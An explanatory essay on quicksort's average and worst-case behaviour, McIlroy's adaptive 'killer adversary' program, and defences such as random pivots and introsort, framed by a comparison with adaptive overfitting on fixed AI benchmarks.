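# Adaptive inputs that slow quicksort, and whether fixed benchmarks can be gamed in the same way

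## Quicksort, test sets and adversaries that adapt

Quicksort is a method for sorting a list. The British computer scientist Tony Hoare devised it in 1959 and published it in 1961, and ordinary software still does much of its sorting with versions of it, including Java's built-in sort for numbers. It is fast on most lists, but on a few it is so slow that a job that normally takes seconds takes hours. *A Killer Adversary for Quicksort* (McIlroy, 1999) describes a short program that produces such a list for almost any version of quicksort by monitoring the sort as it runs.

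An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which people score models. Developers use the same set many times, usually with a slightly changed model, and learn something from every score. Can they use what they learn to make the benchmark inaccurate, much as McIlroy's program makes quicksort slow?

### Three steps and a count

Quicksort starts by choosing one item in the list, called the pivot. Suppose it always chooses the first, so that in the list 4, 6, 2, 7, 1, 3, 5 the pivot is 4. It compares each of the other six items with the pivot and splits them into a smaller part, 2, 1, 3, and a larger part, 6, 7, 5. The 4 is now in its final place between them. Quicksort then does the same to each part. The left part, with 2 as pivot, takes two comparisons and splits into 1 and 3. The right part, with 6 as pivot, takes two more and splits into 5 and 7. A part with one item needs no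 sorting, so the list is in order after 6 + 2 + 2 = 10 comparisons.

That was close to the best case. Splitting n items takes n − 1 comparisons whichever pivot the program picks, so the total depends on how quickly the parts shrink. If every split is even, the parts halve each round, giving about log₂ n rounds. Each round takes fewer than n comparisons, for a total of about n log₂ n. For a million items, that is twenty rounds and at most 20 million comparisons.

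On the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, the same program first picks 1 as the pivot. Nothing is smaller, so six comparisons remove only one item. The same happens with 2 and each later pivot, for a total of 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 comparisons, or in general n(n−1)/2. This is quadratic time, meaning that the number of steps grows with the square of the length, so a list twice as long takes about four times the work. A million items need about 500 billion comparisons. Sedgewick and Wayne, in *Algorithms*, assume that a home computer makes 100 million comparisons a second. At that speed, sorting a million items takes a fifth of a second if the splits are even and 83 minutes if each split removes only one item.

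### The reassuring average

Most lists fall somewhere between these two, and programmers took comfort from where. Ekhad and Zeilberger (2019), in *A Detailed Analysis of Quicksort Running Time*, start from the textbook argument. Suppose that all the items differ and that every order of the list is equally likely. Then the pivot is equally likely to be the smallest item, the second smallest and so on up to the largest. If it is the k-th smallest, it leaves parts of k − 1 and n − k items. Write cₙ for the average number of comparisons on n items. Averaging over k gives

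cₙ = (n − 1) + (2/n)(c₀ + c₁ + … + cₙ₋₁).

The long sum is easy to remove, and *Dual pivot Quicksort* (2015) has the short way of doing it. Multiply the equation by n, write down the same equation for n − 1, and subtract. Nearly everything in the sum cancels, leaving

n·cₙ = (n + 1)·cₙ₋₁ + 2(n − 1).

Divide through by n(n + 1). The quantity cₙ/(n + 1) now grows by 4/(n + 1) − 2/n at each step, and adding up the steps gives

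cₙ = 2(n + 1)Hₙ − 4n,

where Hₙ is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. (Some references print −3n. MathWorld's *Quicksort* explains that this version also charges one unit for choosing each pivot.) Harmonic numbers grow very slowly, roughly as the natural logarithm of n, and so the average stays near the good end of the range. For seven items it is about 13.5 comparisons, against 10 for even splits and 21 for the worst. For a million it is about 24.8 million. As lists get longer the average settles towards 1.39 times n log₂ n.

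Random splits do nearly as well as even ones because a pivot does not have to be near the middle to be useful. Half of the items rank in the middle half of the list, and using any of them as the pivot leaves at most three quarters of the items on the larger side. A list in random order gets a split at least this even about half the time, so the number of rounds still grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

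The number of comparisons also tends to stay close to the average. Sedgewick and Wayne put the standard deviation at about 0.65n, which for a million items is less than 3 percent of the mean. When Ekhad and Zeilberger timed their own program on 100 random lists of 1,000 numbers, the runs took between 0.068 and 0.104 seconds. The full worst case is very rare. If the first item is the pivot, it occurs only when every pivot is the smallest or largest item left, which happens in 64 of the 5,040 possible orders of seven items and about one in 4.6 trillion orders of twenty. Sedgewick and Wayne tell their students that lightning is more likely to strike the computer during the sort than the worst case is to occur, provided the program shuffles the list first.

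Programmers sometimes overlooked the condition. Hoare's comment on the 1961 program, reproduced in Lampos's *COMP0005 (Algorithms) Quicksort* (2019), gives the average number of comparisons but not the worst case. research!rsc's *Killing Quicksort* (2008) observed that most people treat quicksort as an n log n method, even though most versions make no random choices, so their speed depends on whether the data happen to be random enough.

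Real data are often not in random order. Only one of the 5,040 possible orders of seven items is sorted, but people routinely give sorting programs lists that are already sorted or nearly sorted. In *Introspective Sorting and Selection Algorithms*, Musser suspected that the more complicated orders that slow quicksort also occur more often than they would if all orders were equally likely, because short programs can generate them. He mentions a proposal to give more probability to lists that a short program can produce. Under that weighting, quicksort's *average* time is quadratic.

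Bentley and McIlroy (1993), in *Engineering a Sort Function*, report that in the summer of 1991 their colleagues Allan Wilks and Rick Becker noticed that a sort that should have taken minutes had already run for hours. It would have taken weeks to finish. The data rose from 1 to n and then fell back to 1, an "organ-pipe" shape, and the library's quicksort made about n² comparisons to sort these 2n numbers. Bentley and McIlroy looked for a replacement in a dozen Unix libraries and found that they could easily make the sort in every one take quadratic time. One family of these sorts slowed down this way on random lists of zeros and ones.

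Nobody designed the organ-pipe list to slow quicksort. The formula for the average was correct, but it applies to lists drawn at random, and the organ-pipe list wasn't.

### A benchmark as a sample

Benchmark scores rest on an assumption of the same kind. Machine learning usually divides data into a training set and a test set. Developers may do anything they like with the training set, and they compare the resulting models on the test set, a fixed collection of items that they are not supposed to train on. MMLU, a widely quoted test of language models, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. A model's measured score is the share of test items it gets right. People usually want to know its true score, which is the average score it would get over the whole source the items came from.

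*New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, makes nearly the same distinction, between "benchmark accuracy" on the fixed questions and "generalized accuracy" on all questions like them. One model may outscore another on the fixed questions by more than chance would explain, but it can still be unclear which is better on the wider population of questions.

If the test items are drawn at random from the source, and nobody used them to build or choose the model, the typical sampling error of the measured score is √(p(1−p)/N), where p is the true score and N is the number of items. For a model with a true score of 80 percent, that is about 1.3 percentage points on a test of 1,000 items and about 0.3 on a test as long as MMLU. Real benchmarks are seldom a clean random draw from anything well defined, so the true score is partly an idealisation, but it is still what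 readers of the measured score want to know.

The second half of the condition fails in practice. Under statistical theory, the test set should be kept locked away, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, and the popular ones draw millions of downloads and evaluations. Even when organisers hide the answers, they reveal the scores. In a machine learning competition, as Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes it, each team has the whole training set and can repeatedly submit models and see how they perform on the same hidden data.

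A submission is a model, or a list of answers, that someone scores on the test set. The optimiser is the person, team or program that changes the model in response to the score. It makes a change, checks the measured score, keeps the change if the score went up, and tries again. Some of the changes it keeps will be real improvements, but others will happen to suit these particular items and can push the measured score above the true one, an error known as adaptive overfitting. After the first round, the optimiser has chosen the model partly by its results on the test items, so the sampling formula no longer applies to it.

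### Committing in advance, or waiting

Computer scientists classify adversaries by what they know when they must commit to a choice. A guessing game shows the difference. One player thinks of a number from 1 to 100, the other guesses, and after each wrong guess the first player says "higher" or "lower".

Suppose that Anna writes her number on a slip of paper before the first guess. She is a fixed adversary (called "oblivious" in the literature). She may know exactly what method her opponent uses, but she must choose everything before he makes any random choice. If he always starts at 50 and keeps halving the range, she can work out in advance a number that will take him the full seven guesses. She can't do this if he guesses at random, because she has to write her number down before he picks his guesses.

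Ben writes nothing down. He waits for each guess and gives whichever answer leaves more numbers possible. At the end he can name a number that fits all his answers, so his opponent cannot catch him out. Ben is an adaptive adversary, meaning that his next move may depend on everything he has observed so far. Guessing at random does not help against him, because he answers after hearing each guess. If the player follows a fixed routine, Ben has no real advantage over Anna, who could have rehearsed the whole game beforehand.

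McIlroy's program uses Ben's strategy, settling the values in the list only as quicksort compares them. An optimiser with a leaderboard can also choose each move after seeing earlier results, but it adapts models to fixed data, whereas McIlroy's program adapts data to a fixed method. The optimiser need not intend to deceive, because keeping whatever scored well is enough to make its next submission depend on earlier scores.

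The two problems also cause different kinds of harm. Quicksort still returns a correctly sorted list when it takes quadratic time, and whoever is waiting for it will notice the delay. With benchmarks, the harm is an inaccurate measurement. A misleading score takes no longer to produce than an accurate one and looks just like it, so someone has to test the model on fresh data to tell them apart, using new items from the same source that played no part in building or choosing the model. The benchmark counterpart to McIlroy's n² is therefore the gap in percentage points between the measured and true scores. How wide can an optimiser make that gap by scoring models repeatedly, and how wide have developers made it in practice?

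## How McIlroy's program builds a slow input while the sort runs

A general-purpose sorting program has to work on kinds of data its author never thought of, so its users supply the comparison. In C, the standard sorting function, qsort, takes a list and a comparison function written by the caller. Given two items, the comparison function returns a negative number if the first belongs earlier, a positive number if it belongs later, and zero if they tie. These return values are the only information qsort gets about the items.

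McIlroy put his attack in the comparison function. The items have no values when the sort starts. The function assigns values as the sort calls it, choosing them so that each pivot is close to the smallest item in its part of the list. The sort runs exactly as it would on a real list with those values.

McIlroy's comparison function returns quickly, but it slows qsort by increasing the number of times qsort calls it. Anyone who controls the comparison function could slow a sort more crudely by making the function itself slow. McIlroy's method also produces a list of numbers that will slow the same sort even with an ordinary comparison function.

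### Gas and solid items

McIlroy calls an item gas while its value is undecided and solid once the program has fixed its value. All n items start as gas. The program gives out the values 0, 1, 2 and so on in increasing order, so each newly fixed item is larger than every item fixed before it. Three rules cover every call:

- If both items are solid, compare their values.
- If one is solid and the other is gas, the solid one is smaller.
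- If both are gas, fix one of them at the next unused value. It is now solid, and therefore the smaller of the two.

The program never has to take back an answer. Once it has reported that a solid item is smaller than a gas one, that stays true, because any value the gas item receives later will be higher than all the values already used. Only one item is still gas when the sort finishes. If more were left, they would be next to each other at the top of the sorted list, and the sort must have compared any two neighbors directly, since no other comparison could show which comes first. Comparing two gas items makes one of them solid. The last gas item takes the top value, n − 1, so the finished list contains the numbers from 0 to n − 1 and agrees with every answer the sort received.

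Suppose quicksort is splitting part of the list, its pivot is solid, and nearly all the other items are gas. Every gas item counts as larger than the pivot, so nearly everything lands on one side. Quicksort compares items only with the pivot during the split, so the gas items stay gas and the same thing can happen at the next level.

The program needs to make the pivot solid, but the comparison function receives only pairs of items, with no indication of which, if either, is the pivot. McIlroy's solution relies on the pivot appearing in one comparison after another. The program keeps track of a pivot candidate, the item that most recently remained gas after a comparison. When the sort compares two gas items, the program makes the candidate solid if it is one of them. Otherwise, it makes the second item passed to the comparison function solid.

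The program can guess the pivot wrongly at most once per split. When a pivot that is still gas first meets another gas item, the program may fix the pivot immediately. If it fixes the other item instead, the pivot stays gas and becomes the candidate. Every comparison during the split involves the pivot, so no other item can replace it as the candidate before the next gas item arrives. The program then fixes the pivot, and the wrong guess has sent only one extra item to the smaller side.

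McIlroy also had to allow for sorts that copy items, since a copy made while an item was gas would not show the value the item received later. His program therefore gives qsort a list of labels to sort and keeps the values in a separate table that qsort doesn't rearrange, so a copy of label 17 still leads to the current value of item 17. The comparison function is about a dozen lines long.

### Six items, fifteen comparisons

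This example sorts six items, A to F, with a quicksort that always uses the first item as pivot. It keeps the other items in the same relative order when it splits them, and it calls the comparison function with the item as the first argument and the pivot as the second.

The first call compares B with A. Both are gas and B is not the candidate, so the program fixes the second of the pair, A, at 0, and B counts as larger. The next four calls compare C, D, E and F with A. These four are still gas and A is now solid, so they count as larger too. The five comparisons have put one item, A, in its place. The same then happens to B, C and D.

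| Pivot | Items compared with it | Value fixed | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D, E, F | A = 0 | 5 |
| B | C, D, E, F | B = 1 | 4 |
| C | D, E, F | C = 2 | 3 |
| D | E, F | D = 3 | 2 |
| E | F | F = 4 | 1 |

The last row differs from the others because the program fixes F instead of the pivot, E. F was the last item compared with D and was still gas afterwards, so it is the candidate when the sort compares it with E. E keeps the top value, 5, and the list from A to F is 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 4. The sort has made 15 comparisons, the most this quicksort can make on six items. The average over all orders is about 10.3.

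That list is almost sorted, and a quicksort that picks the first item as its pivot is known to be slow on sorted lists. McIlroy's program produced the list by responding to the comparisons it received, without any built-in rule about first items or sorted lists.

If the same quicksort passes the pivot first and the item second, the total number of comparisons drops from 15 to 11. The first level is unchanged. At the second, the sort compares B with C while F is the candidate, so the program fixes the second of the pair, which is now C. B becomes the candidate, and the program fixes it when the sort compares it with D. This level therefore removes two items from the larger side instead of one, and the final list is 0, 2, 1, 4, 3, 5. On long lists, changing the order in this way halves the number of comparisons.

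### How the cost depends on the pivot rule

Suppose that each level removes s items from the larger side, counting the pivot. Splitting m items takes about m comparisons, so the total is roughly

n + (n − s) + (n − 2s) + …

The sum has about n/s terms with an average size of n/2, so it comes to about n²/(2s). A quicksort that loses one item per level makes about n²/2 comparisons, and one that loses two makes about n²/4. Choosing pivots more carefully raises s, but the time remains quadratic as long as s doesn't grow with the length of the list.

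McIlroy ran his program against four versions of qsort. The one in Digital Unix used the middle item as the pivot, which happened to make the program fix two items at every level. For an even n, the total number of comparisons is then (n − 1) + (n − 3) + … + 1, the sum of the first n/2 odd numbers, which equals (n/2)², or 0.25n². For 64 items that is 1,024 comparisons, while a plain quicksort averages about 361 on lists in random order. For a million items it is 250 billion, which would take about 42 minutes at 100 million comparisons a second.

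The qsort in Irix, another version of Unix, used the median of three items, the one with the middle value, as its pivot. This makes very uneven splits rarer on ordinary data, but against McIlroy's program the Irix sort also made 0.25n² comparisons. Finding the median of three gas items requires comparing them, and these comparisons fix the values of two. The larger of those two becomes the pivot and the smaller goes below it, while the third is still gas and joins everything else on the larger side. Each level therefore removes two items, as in the Digital sort, and McIlroy called the search for the median "wasted effort".

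The third sort was the one Bentley and McIlroy wrote after the organ-pipe incident. In lists of more than 40 items, it takes nine evenly spaced items, finds the median of each group of three, and uses the median of those three medians as its pivot. McIlroy's program fixes two items in each group, so six become solid at each level. (Two of the six have values just above the pivot's and leave the larger side one level later, but in the long run six leave per level.) The formula then gives n²/12, or 0.083n², and McIlroy measured 0.088n². The nine items may sometimes include a few that are already solid, which would explain the excess because the program then fixes fewer new ones.

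The last was a Windows version of the qsort supplied with gcc, a C compiler. It made about 0.097n² comparisons, and McIlroy listed its pivot rule as a question mark. Applying the formula in reverse to that count suggests that the sort removes about five items at each level.

These figures come from single runs, each long enough to force more than 10 million comparisons. McIlroy checked that the growth was quadratic by confirming that a list twice as long took at least 3.99 times as many comparisons. In *A numerical analysis of Quicksort*, Hartmann (2015) repeated the attack on his own quicksorts with lists of up to a million items and worked out the true worst case for each pivot rule.

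| Pivot rule | Items lost per level | Predicted | McIlroy's count | Hartmann's count for 100,000 items | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle item | 2 | 0.25n² | 0.25n² | 2.50 billion (0.25n²) | 0.5n² |
| Median of three | 2 | 0.25n² | 0.25n² | 2.50 billion (0.25n²) | 0.25n² |
| Median of three medians | 6 | 0.083n² | 0.088n² | 0.83 billion (0.083n²) | 0.125n² |

McIlroy's program does not always find the worst possible list. It reaches the maximum when the pivot is the median of three, half the maximum when it is the middle item, and two thirds when it is the median of medians. These differences matter little in practice when sorting a million items.

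### Which sorts it works on

McIlroy needed five assumptions about the sort, and wrote that every quicksort he had seen satisfied them:

1. It runs as a single thread, making one comparison at a time.
2. It chooses each pivot using a number of comparisons that does not grow with the list.
3. It then splits the list in one unbroken series of comparisons, all of them involving the pivot.
4. It does nothing with the data except compare and copy them.
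5. It compares only items from the list, or copies of those items.

The comment at the top of the original program, McIlroy (1998), lists all of these except the fourth. The fourth rules out, for example, a sort that reads the digits of a number directly, because the comparison function would have no influence over what the sort read. The fifth rules out a pivot that the sort invents, such as the average of two items.

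The size of the slowdown depends most on the second assumption. If a sort examined a tenth of the list before choosing its pivot, the program would have to fix the values of a large share of the items, and many of them would fall below the pivot. Hartmann tried a quicksort that always samples between a fifteenth and a fifth of the list. On 100,000 items, the attack forced 2.8 million comparisons, compared with 2.5 billion for median-of-three quicksort.

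McIlroy's program can fail completely against sorts of a different design. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and moves each to the left until its left-hand neighbour is no larger. It can need as many as n(n−1)/2 comparisons, but McIlroy's program made it use only n − 1, the fewest possible. In the first comparison, the program fixes the first item's value below the second's, and the second becomes the pivot candidate. When the sort compares the second item with the third, the program fixes the second at the next value up because it is the candidate. This repeats for each new item, so every item is larger than the one to its left and stays where it is, and the finished input is a sorted list.

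Many recent sorts begin by scanning the list for stretches that are already in order. Because the scan compares neighbours, the program gives these sorts a sorted list too. Sotomayor (2026), in *SotSort*, met this problem when he tested a new sort and three existing ones with McIlroy's program. He avoided it by choosing between one in a thousand and one in ten of the positions at random and fixing their values in advance. The four sorts then made at most 3.67 n log₂ n comparisons. None became quadratic, which he describes as evidence, not proof.

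Other attacks can also use the idea of deciding values late. An early version of Sotomayor's sort had a flaw in the part that counts uneven splits. Tests on large numbers of generated inputs missed it, and he noticed it only while writing a proof that the sort always finishes. With the flaw put back, a different program that also leaves values undecided made the sort's quicksort use 167 comparisons per item on 1,000 items and 1,335 on 8,000. The number of comparisons per item grew in proportion to the length, so the total was quadratic.

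### The live attack and the saved input

At the end of a run, the program's table holds an ordinary list of numbers, which anyone can give to the same sort with a comparison function that compares the actual numbers. If the sort is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same steps on the same data, each comparison will be the same as before and get the same answer, starting with the first. The quicksort in the example makes 15 comparisons every time it sorts the list 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 4.

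An attacker can therefore use McIlroy's method in two ways. In a live attack, the comparison function chooses the values while the sort runs, so the attacker has to control that function. With a saved input, the attacker only has to supply data, which is much easier. Muqaddas (2015), in *Triple State QuickSort*, imagines someone entering such data into an accounting program or database through its normal forms, then repeatedly asking the software to sort the data until the system fails.

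Contestants on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, do something similar when they try to break one another's solutions with difficult test inputs. One user, MZuenni, told people whose solutions had failed that Java's built-in sort for whole numbers is deterministic, and that a prepared list had pushed them over the time limit. Such lists can depend closely on the code they target. __declspec, in *Is it possible to hack java's quicksort?*, reported that one generator defeated Java's sort for the "int" type of whole number but not for the "long" type. Another user replied that the generator was essentially a copy of Java's sorting code, altered to pick the worst pivot each time. Some lists do work against more than one sort, though. research!rsc found that the quicksort in the GNU C library takes quadratic time on the same kind of input as Digital's.

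People had constructed lists that slow quicksort by hand long before McIlroy automated this. Erkiö (1984), in *The worst case permutation for median-of-three quicksort*, dealt with the median-of-three pivot rule. Chaudhuri and Dempster (1993), in *A note on slowing Quicksort*, gave a fast procedure for quicksort that uses the middle item as its pivot. Musser later published a sequence for the median of three, citing earlier work. Programming Praxis' *A Median-Of-Three Killer Sequence* (2016) writes it out for 20 items. The odd numbers fill the first ten places, alternating between small ones (1 to 9) and large ones (11 to 19), so the list begins 1, 11, 3, 13. The even numbers from 2 to 20 follow in order.

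The sort compares the first, eleventh and last items, 1, 2 and 20, and takes 2 as its pivot. Only the 1 is smaller, so the split swaps the 2 with the 11 and removes the 1 and the 2, leaving 18 items. The first, middle and last items are now 3, 4 and 20, so the pivot is 4, and again only one item is smaller. Musser proved that for any length N divisible by four, this continues for N/4 splits, until half the list remains. Those splits alone take about 3N²/16 comparisons, three quarters of the number McIlroy's program forces on a sort with the same pivot rule. In Musser's test, a widely used C++ sort took 172 seconds to sort 100,000 items in this order, while introsort, his own safeguarded version, took 0.83 seconds.

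To construct a sequence like this, someone has to study the pivot rule and work out a pattern that survives each round of swaps. The pattern can also fail if the code differs slightly from what its inventor assumed. Programming Praxis set the sequence as an exercise, and one reader noticed that it slowed the site's own quicksort only sixfold, far less than a quadratic slowdown should have. He thought this was probably because that version did not place the pivot between the two parts after a split. McIlroy's program would have adjusted to that detail, because it works from the comparisons the actual code makes.

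Bentley and McIlroy came close to the automatic method in 1993. In a footnote to their paper, they described how to alter quicksort itself so that the code for choosing a pivot gives increasing values to unknown items and the code for splitting treats unknown items as large. This works, but someone has to have the source code and find the right places to change. The 1999 version does everything in the comparison function, using the pivot candidate to distinguish choosing a pivot from splitting. McIlroy kept the older approach for sorts that do not let the caller supply a comparison function.

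McIlroy's program also produced quadratic running time, which a careful set of fixed tests had not. Before releasing their sort, Bentley and McIlroy ran it on all the hard cases they could find in the literature, in lists of up to 1,025 items, and it never needed more than 1.5n log₂ n comparisons. For 1,024 items that is about 15,000, whereas McIlroy's program, at 0.088n², would force about 92,000. Their footnote shows that they knew quadratic time was still possible.

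A saved input slows a quicksort only if the sort chooses the same pivots again. Muqaddas points out that if a quicksort picks its pivots at random, its random number generator will be in a different state by the time the list is finished, and the list will do no harm. He offers this as a correction to McIlroy, who wrote that the method works even on quicksorts with random pivots. But McIlroy was describing the live attack, which sets the values only after the sort has chosen its pivot. The saved list is fixed in advance, like the number on Anna's slip of paper in the guessing game.

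## Random pivots, guaranteed fallbacks and what each protects against

Programmers have responded to inputs that slow quicksort, like McIlroy's, in three ways. Some pick pivots at random, so nobody can prepare a bad list beforehand. Others make the sort count its levels of splitting and switch to a slower but safe method when there are too many. The rest keep a fast, predictable pivot rule and accept the risk, because bad lists rarely occur by chance. The choice depends largely on whether an attacker can choose the results of comparisons while the sort runs or can only supply a list prepared in advance.

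### Random pivots against a saved input

If quicksort picks each pivot uniformly at random from the part it is about to split, it makes an expected cₙ = 2(n + 1)Hₙ − 4n comparisons on any list of n distinct items, whatever their order. This equals the average over lists in random order.

The proof is by induction. Lists of zero or one item need no comparisons. Suppose that, for every list shorter than n, the initial order does not affect the expected number of comparisons. A list of n items has exactly one item of each rank, so a random first pivot is the k-th smallest with probability 1/n for each k. The split takes n − 1 comparisons and leaves parts of k − 1 and n − k items. Whoever wrote the list has some influence over the order within those parts, but by assumption that order does not affect the expected number of comparisons. Averaging over k therefore gives the same equation, and the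 same solution, as for lists in random order. List, Maucher and colleagues (2004), in *Randomized Quicksort and the Entropy of the Random Number Generator*, state the result as (2 ln 2) n log₂ n, or about 1.39 n log₂ n, minus a term proportional to n.

The formula is the same, but it now describes an average over the sort's own choices instead of over lists. It therefore holds for sorted lists, organ-pipe lists and any list that McIlroy's program has saved. Every pivot could still be the smallest or largest item left, but this is now as unlikely on any list as it was on a list in random order.

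In a 2013 discussion among users of the D programming language, Ivan Kazmenko described the saved-list attack. Alexandrescu (2013), in *Worst-case performance of quickSort / getPivot*, replied that this "won't do with randomized pivot selection". Kazmenko had already named an exception. Programs that need reproducible results often store the seed, the value from which a generator computes its random numbers. If the sort starts from the same seed each time, it picks the same pivots, and sorting the saved list takes quadratic time again. Timon Gehr objected that such a sort isn't making independent random picks. He was right, but a programmer who fixes a seed to make debugging easier may not notice that this also removes the protection.

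### Random pivots against the live attack

The proof does not cover the live attack, because it relies on every item having a rank when quicksort picks the pivot. During a live attack, most items are still gas at that point and have no rank. Whichever gas item quicksort picks, McIlroy's program soon gives it a value below all the remaining gas, so a different pick would have split the items just as unevenly.

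The OpenBSD operating system's tests include *antiqsort.c*, a copy of McIlroy's program. The file lists the number of comparisons for four sorts on 4,096 items. Two of them, introsort and heapsort, have a guaranteed worst case, and heapsort uses no pivots.

| Sort | Live attack | Same list saved and sorted again |
|---|---|---|
| Random pivot | 8,388,649 | about 56,500 on average |
| Bentley and McIlroy's | 1,645,585 | 1,645,585 |
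| Introsort | 151,580 | 151,580 |
| Heapsort | 48,233 | 48,233 |

The figure of 56,500 comes from 2(n + 1)Hₙ − 4n with n = 4,096 items. The other three sorts make no random choices in their usual form, so a saved list slows them as much as the live attack did.

The live attack forces the random-pivot sort to make almost exactly n²/2 comparisons, because each level removes only one item. That is about 148 times as many as on the saved list, and five times as many as Bentley and McIlroy's deterministic sort makes, since that sort removes about six items per level. Random pivots are the best protection in the table for a quicksort against a saved list, but they are useless against an opponent who answers after each pivot is picked.

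Alexandrescu thought the live attack "a tad tenuous" as a practical threat, which seems right for most software. Random pivots protect against saved lists as long as the attacker cannot predict the pivots.

### How good the random numbers have to be

Most programs compute their random numbers, so only the seed can be truly random. A linear congruential generator, for example, multiplies the previous number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the remainder after dividing by a third. Karloff and Raghavan (1993), in *Randomized algorithms and pseudorandom numbers*, studied sorting with simple generators like this and a small random seed. List and colleagues summarise the paper as showing that, with a linear congruential generator, the number of comparisons quicksort makes grows at least as fast as n² in the worst case.

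Karloff and Raghavan also found that a small amount of randomness can be enough if the numbers generated from it are sufficiently independent. A sequence is k-independent if each number is uniformly random and any k of them are independent. For a version of quicksort that takes its pivots from a sequence computed in advance, they proved that 5-independence keeps the expected time proportional to n log n on every input. *Quicksort, Largest Bucket, and Min-Wise Hashing with Limited Independence* (Knudsen and Stöckel, 2015) showed that 4-independence is enough, and that even 2-independence keeps the expected time within a multiple of n(log n)². A polynomial with four random coefficients generates a 4-independent sequence, so four random numbers can be enough for the whole sort. Knudsen and Stöckel noted that nobody had yet analysed the usual textbook version of random quicksort in this way.

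List and colleagues worked out how the cost rises as the randomness runs short. They measured randomness by min-entropy: a generator has min-entropy k if it picks no position with probability greater than 2⁻ᵏ. Choosing evenly among 4,096 items gives 12 bits, and always choosing the first item gives none. Write T(n) for the expected number of comparisons with the least favourable generator of min-entropy k and the least favourable list. Their bounds are

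T(n) ≤ (4n²/2ᵏ) · log₂ n / log₂(2n/2ᵏ)

and, up to a constant factor,

T(n) ≥ 2n(n + 1) / ((2ᵏ + 1) · log₂(2(n + 1)/2ᵏ)).

For 4,096 items and 4 bits, these come to about 5.6 million and 219,000. A specific case narrows this wide range. Suppose the list is already sorted and the generator picks each pivot uniformly from the first eight and last eight positions of the part being split, which gives 4 bits of min-entropy. The larger side is then one to eight items shorter than the part that was split, 4.5 on average, so the total is about n²/9, or 1.9 million comparisons. With full randomness, it would be about 56,500.

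A slight bias does much less harm. List and colleagues also considered a source of random bits in which the chance of a 1 can depend on earlier bits but always stays between δ and 1 − δ. The expected number of comparisons is then at most a constant times n^(2−H(δ)) · √(log n), where H(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ). The exponent of n is about 1.03 if the chance can vary between 40 and 60 percent, and about 1.5 if it can vary between 11 and 89 percent.

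Bias in the random number generator is probably less of a worry in practice than an attacker learning the seed. An attacker who knows the seed can work out every pivot in advance, even if the generator is statistically excellent.

### How introsort guarantees its worst case

Musser objected to random pivots because a single random item gives less even splits than the median of three, and he found that drawing three random positions for every split took too long. List and colleagues put the leading term at about 1.19 n log₂ n for a random median of three, compared with 1.39 n log₂ n for a single random pivot.

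His alternative, introsort, starts as a median-of-three quicksort and switches to heapsort if the splitting goes too deep. Heapsort arranges the items in a tree in which no item is larger than the one above it, removes the largest from the top, repairs the tree and repeats. Each repair takes at most about 2 log₂ n comparisons, so heapsort makes at most about 2n log₂ n comparisons on any input. Heapsort is slower than quicksort on most lists, even when it makes fewer comparisons, because it moves items more often and jumps around in memory.

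Introsort works as follows:

1. Set a depth limit of 2 log₂ n, with the logarithm rounded down. This is 24 for 4,096 items and 38 for a million.
2. If the current part is very short (16 items is a common threshold), leave it for step 5.
3. If the limit has reached zero, sort the current part with heapsort.
4. Otherwise, lower the limit by one, take the median of the first, middle and last items as the pivot, and split. Go back to step 2 for each of the two parts, using the lowered limit for both.
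5. When nothing is left to split, run insertion sort over the whole list. This is cheap because every item is already close to its final place.

The parts at any one level do not overlap, so splitting all of them takes roughly n comparisons at most. There are at most 2 log₂ n levels, so all the splitting takes at most about 2n log₂ n comparisons. The parts that go to heapsort don't overlap either, so sorting them all stays within heapsort's bound for the full list. The total is therefore proportional to n log n at worst. This bound holds wherever the pivots fall and whenever the items received their values, so it covers the live attack as well as the saved list.

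The 151,580 comparisons listed by OpenBSD fit this account. McIlroy's program makes each level of a median-of-three quicksort remove only two items, so 24 levels on 4,096 items take about 98,000 comparisons. Heapsort on the rest takes about 48,000 and the final insertion sort about 4,000, for a total of about 150,000. An attacker can make introsort do nearly three times as many comparisons as a random-pivot quicksort averages, but the ratio doesn't keep growing with the length of the list.

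Musser also described "two-faced" lists, on which introsort does worse than plain quicksort. He took a list that slows median-of-three quicksort and shuffled most of the items that would remain after the first 2 log₂ n splits. By the time introsort switches to heapsort, the difficult part is over and quicksort would have finished quickly. He reported that introsort was never slower than quicksort by nearly as much as quicksort can be slower than introsort.

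Introsort, which Musser published in 1997, starts as quicksort and switches to heapsort if the recursion gets too deep. Ordinary lists almost never reach that limit, and on random lists Musser counted almost the same number of operations for introsort as for quicksort. McIlroy wrote in 1999 that programmers cannot defend a sorting function against all inputs "without great sacrifice of speed", which is fair for a sort that remains a quicksort to the end. Such a sort could guarantee even splits by finding the exact median each time, but Musser considered that useless in practice because the result is much slower than heapsort.

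### Java and the Codeforces hacks

For years, Java's built-in sort for numbers had no such guard. It used dual-pivot quicksort, which splits a list into three parts around two pivots, and it chose the pivots deterministically. Buis (2015), in *java.util.DualPivotQuickSort does not guarantee NlogN time*, proposed adding Musser's depth limit. Lea (2015), a contributor to Java's core libraries, answered that he believed the developers had considered this and rejected it, because the patterns that cause quadratic time "practically never occur". He questioned slowing down the sort for such cases, but added that evidence to the contrary would be worth considering.

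Buis replied that the guard would add one integer to each call, which the sort would lower by one and compare with zero. He suggested a limit of 4 log₂ n, twice Musser's, so that heapsort would almost never run. He also pointed out that very uneven splits can make calls nest so deeply that the program runs out of stack, the memory that holds unfinished calls, and crashes.

Lea was judging how often bad lists appear on their own, and he may well have been right. On Codeforces, though, contestants had a reason to supply them. A contestant can read another's program and try to break it with a test input, which the site calls a hack. By December 2018, when MZuenni posted the warning about Java's built-in Arrays.sort, a generator for such inputs was already available, and many problem setters knew about it.

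MZuenni listed three remedies for contestants: shuffle the array before sorting it, store the numbers as objects, or put them in a list and call Collections.sort. The last two work because Java sorts objects with a form of mergesort, which sorts the two halves of a list and then merges them, so it has no pivots to exploit. Shuffling gives a deterministic quicksort the same protection as random pivots. That is enough here because the live attack needs a comparison function, which Java's sort for numbers does not accept. The attacker must not be able to predict the shuffle's seed, however, and anyone who opened the code could read a fixed seed written into it.

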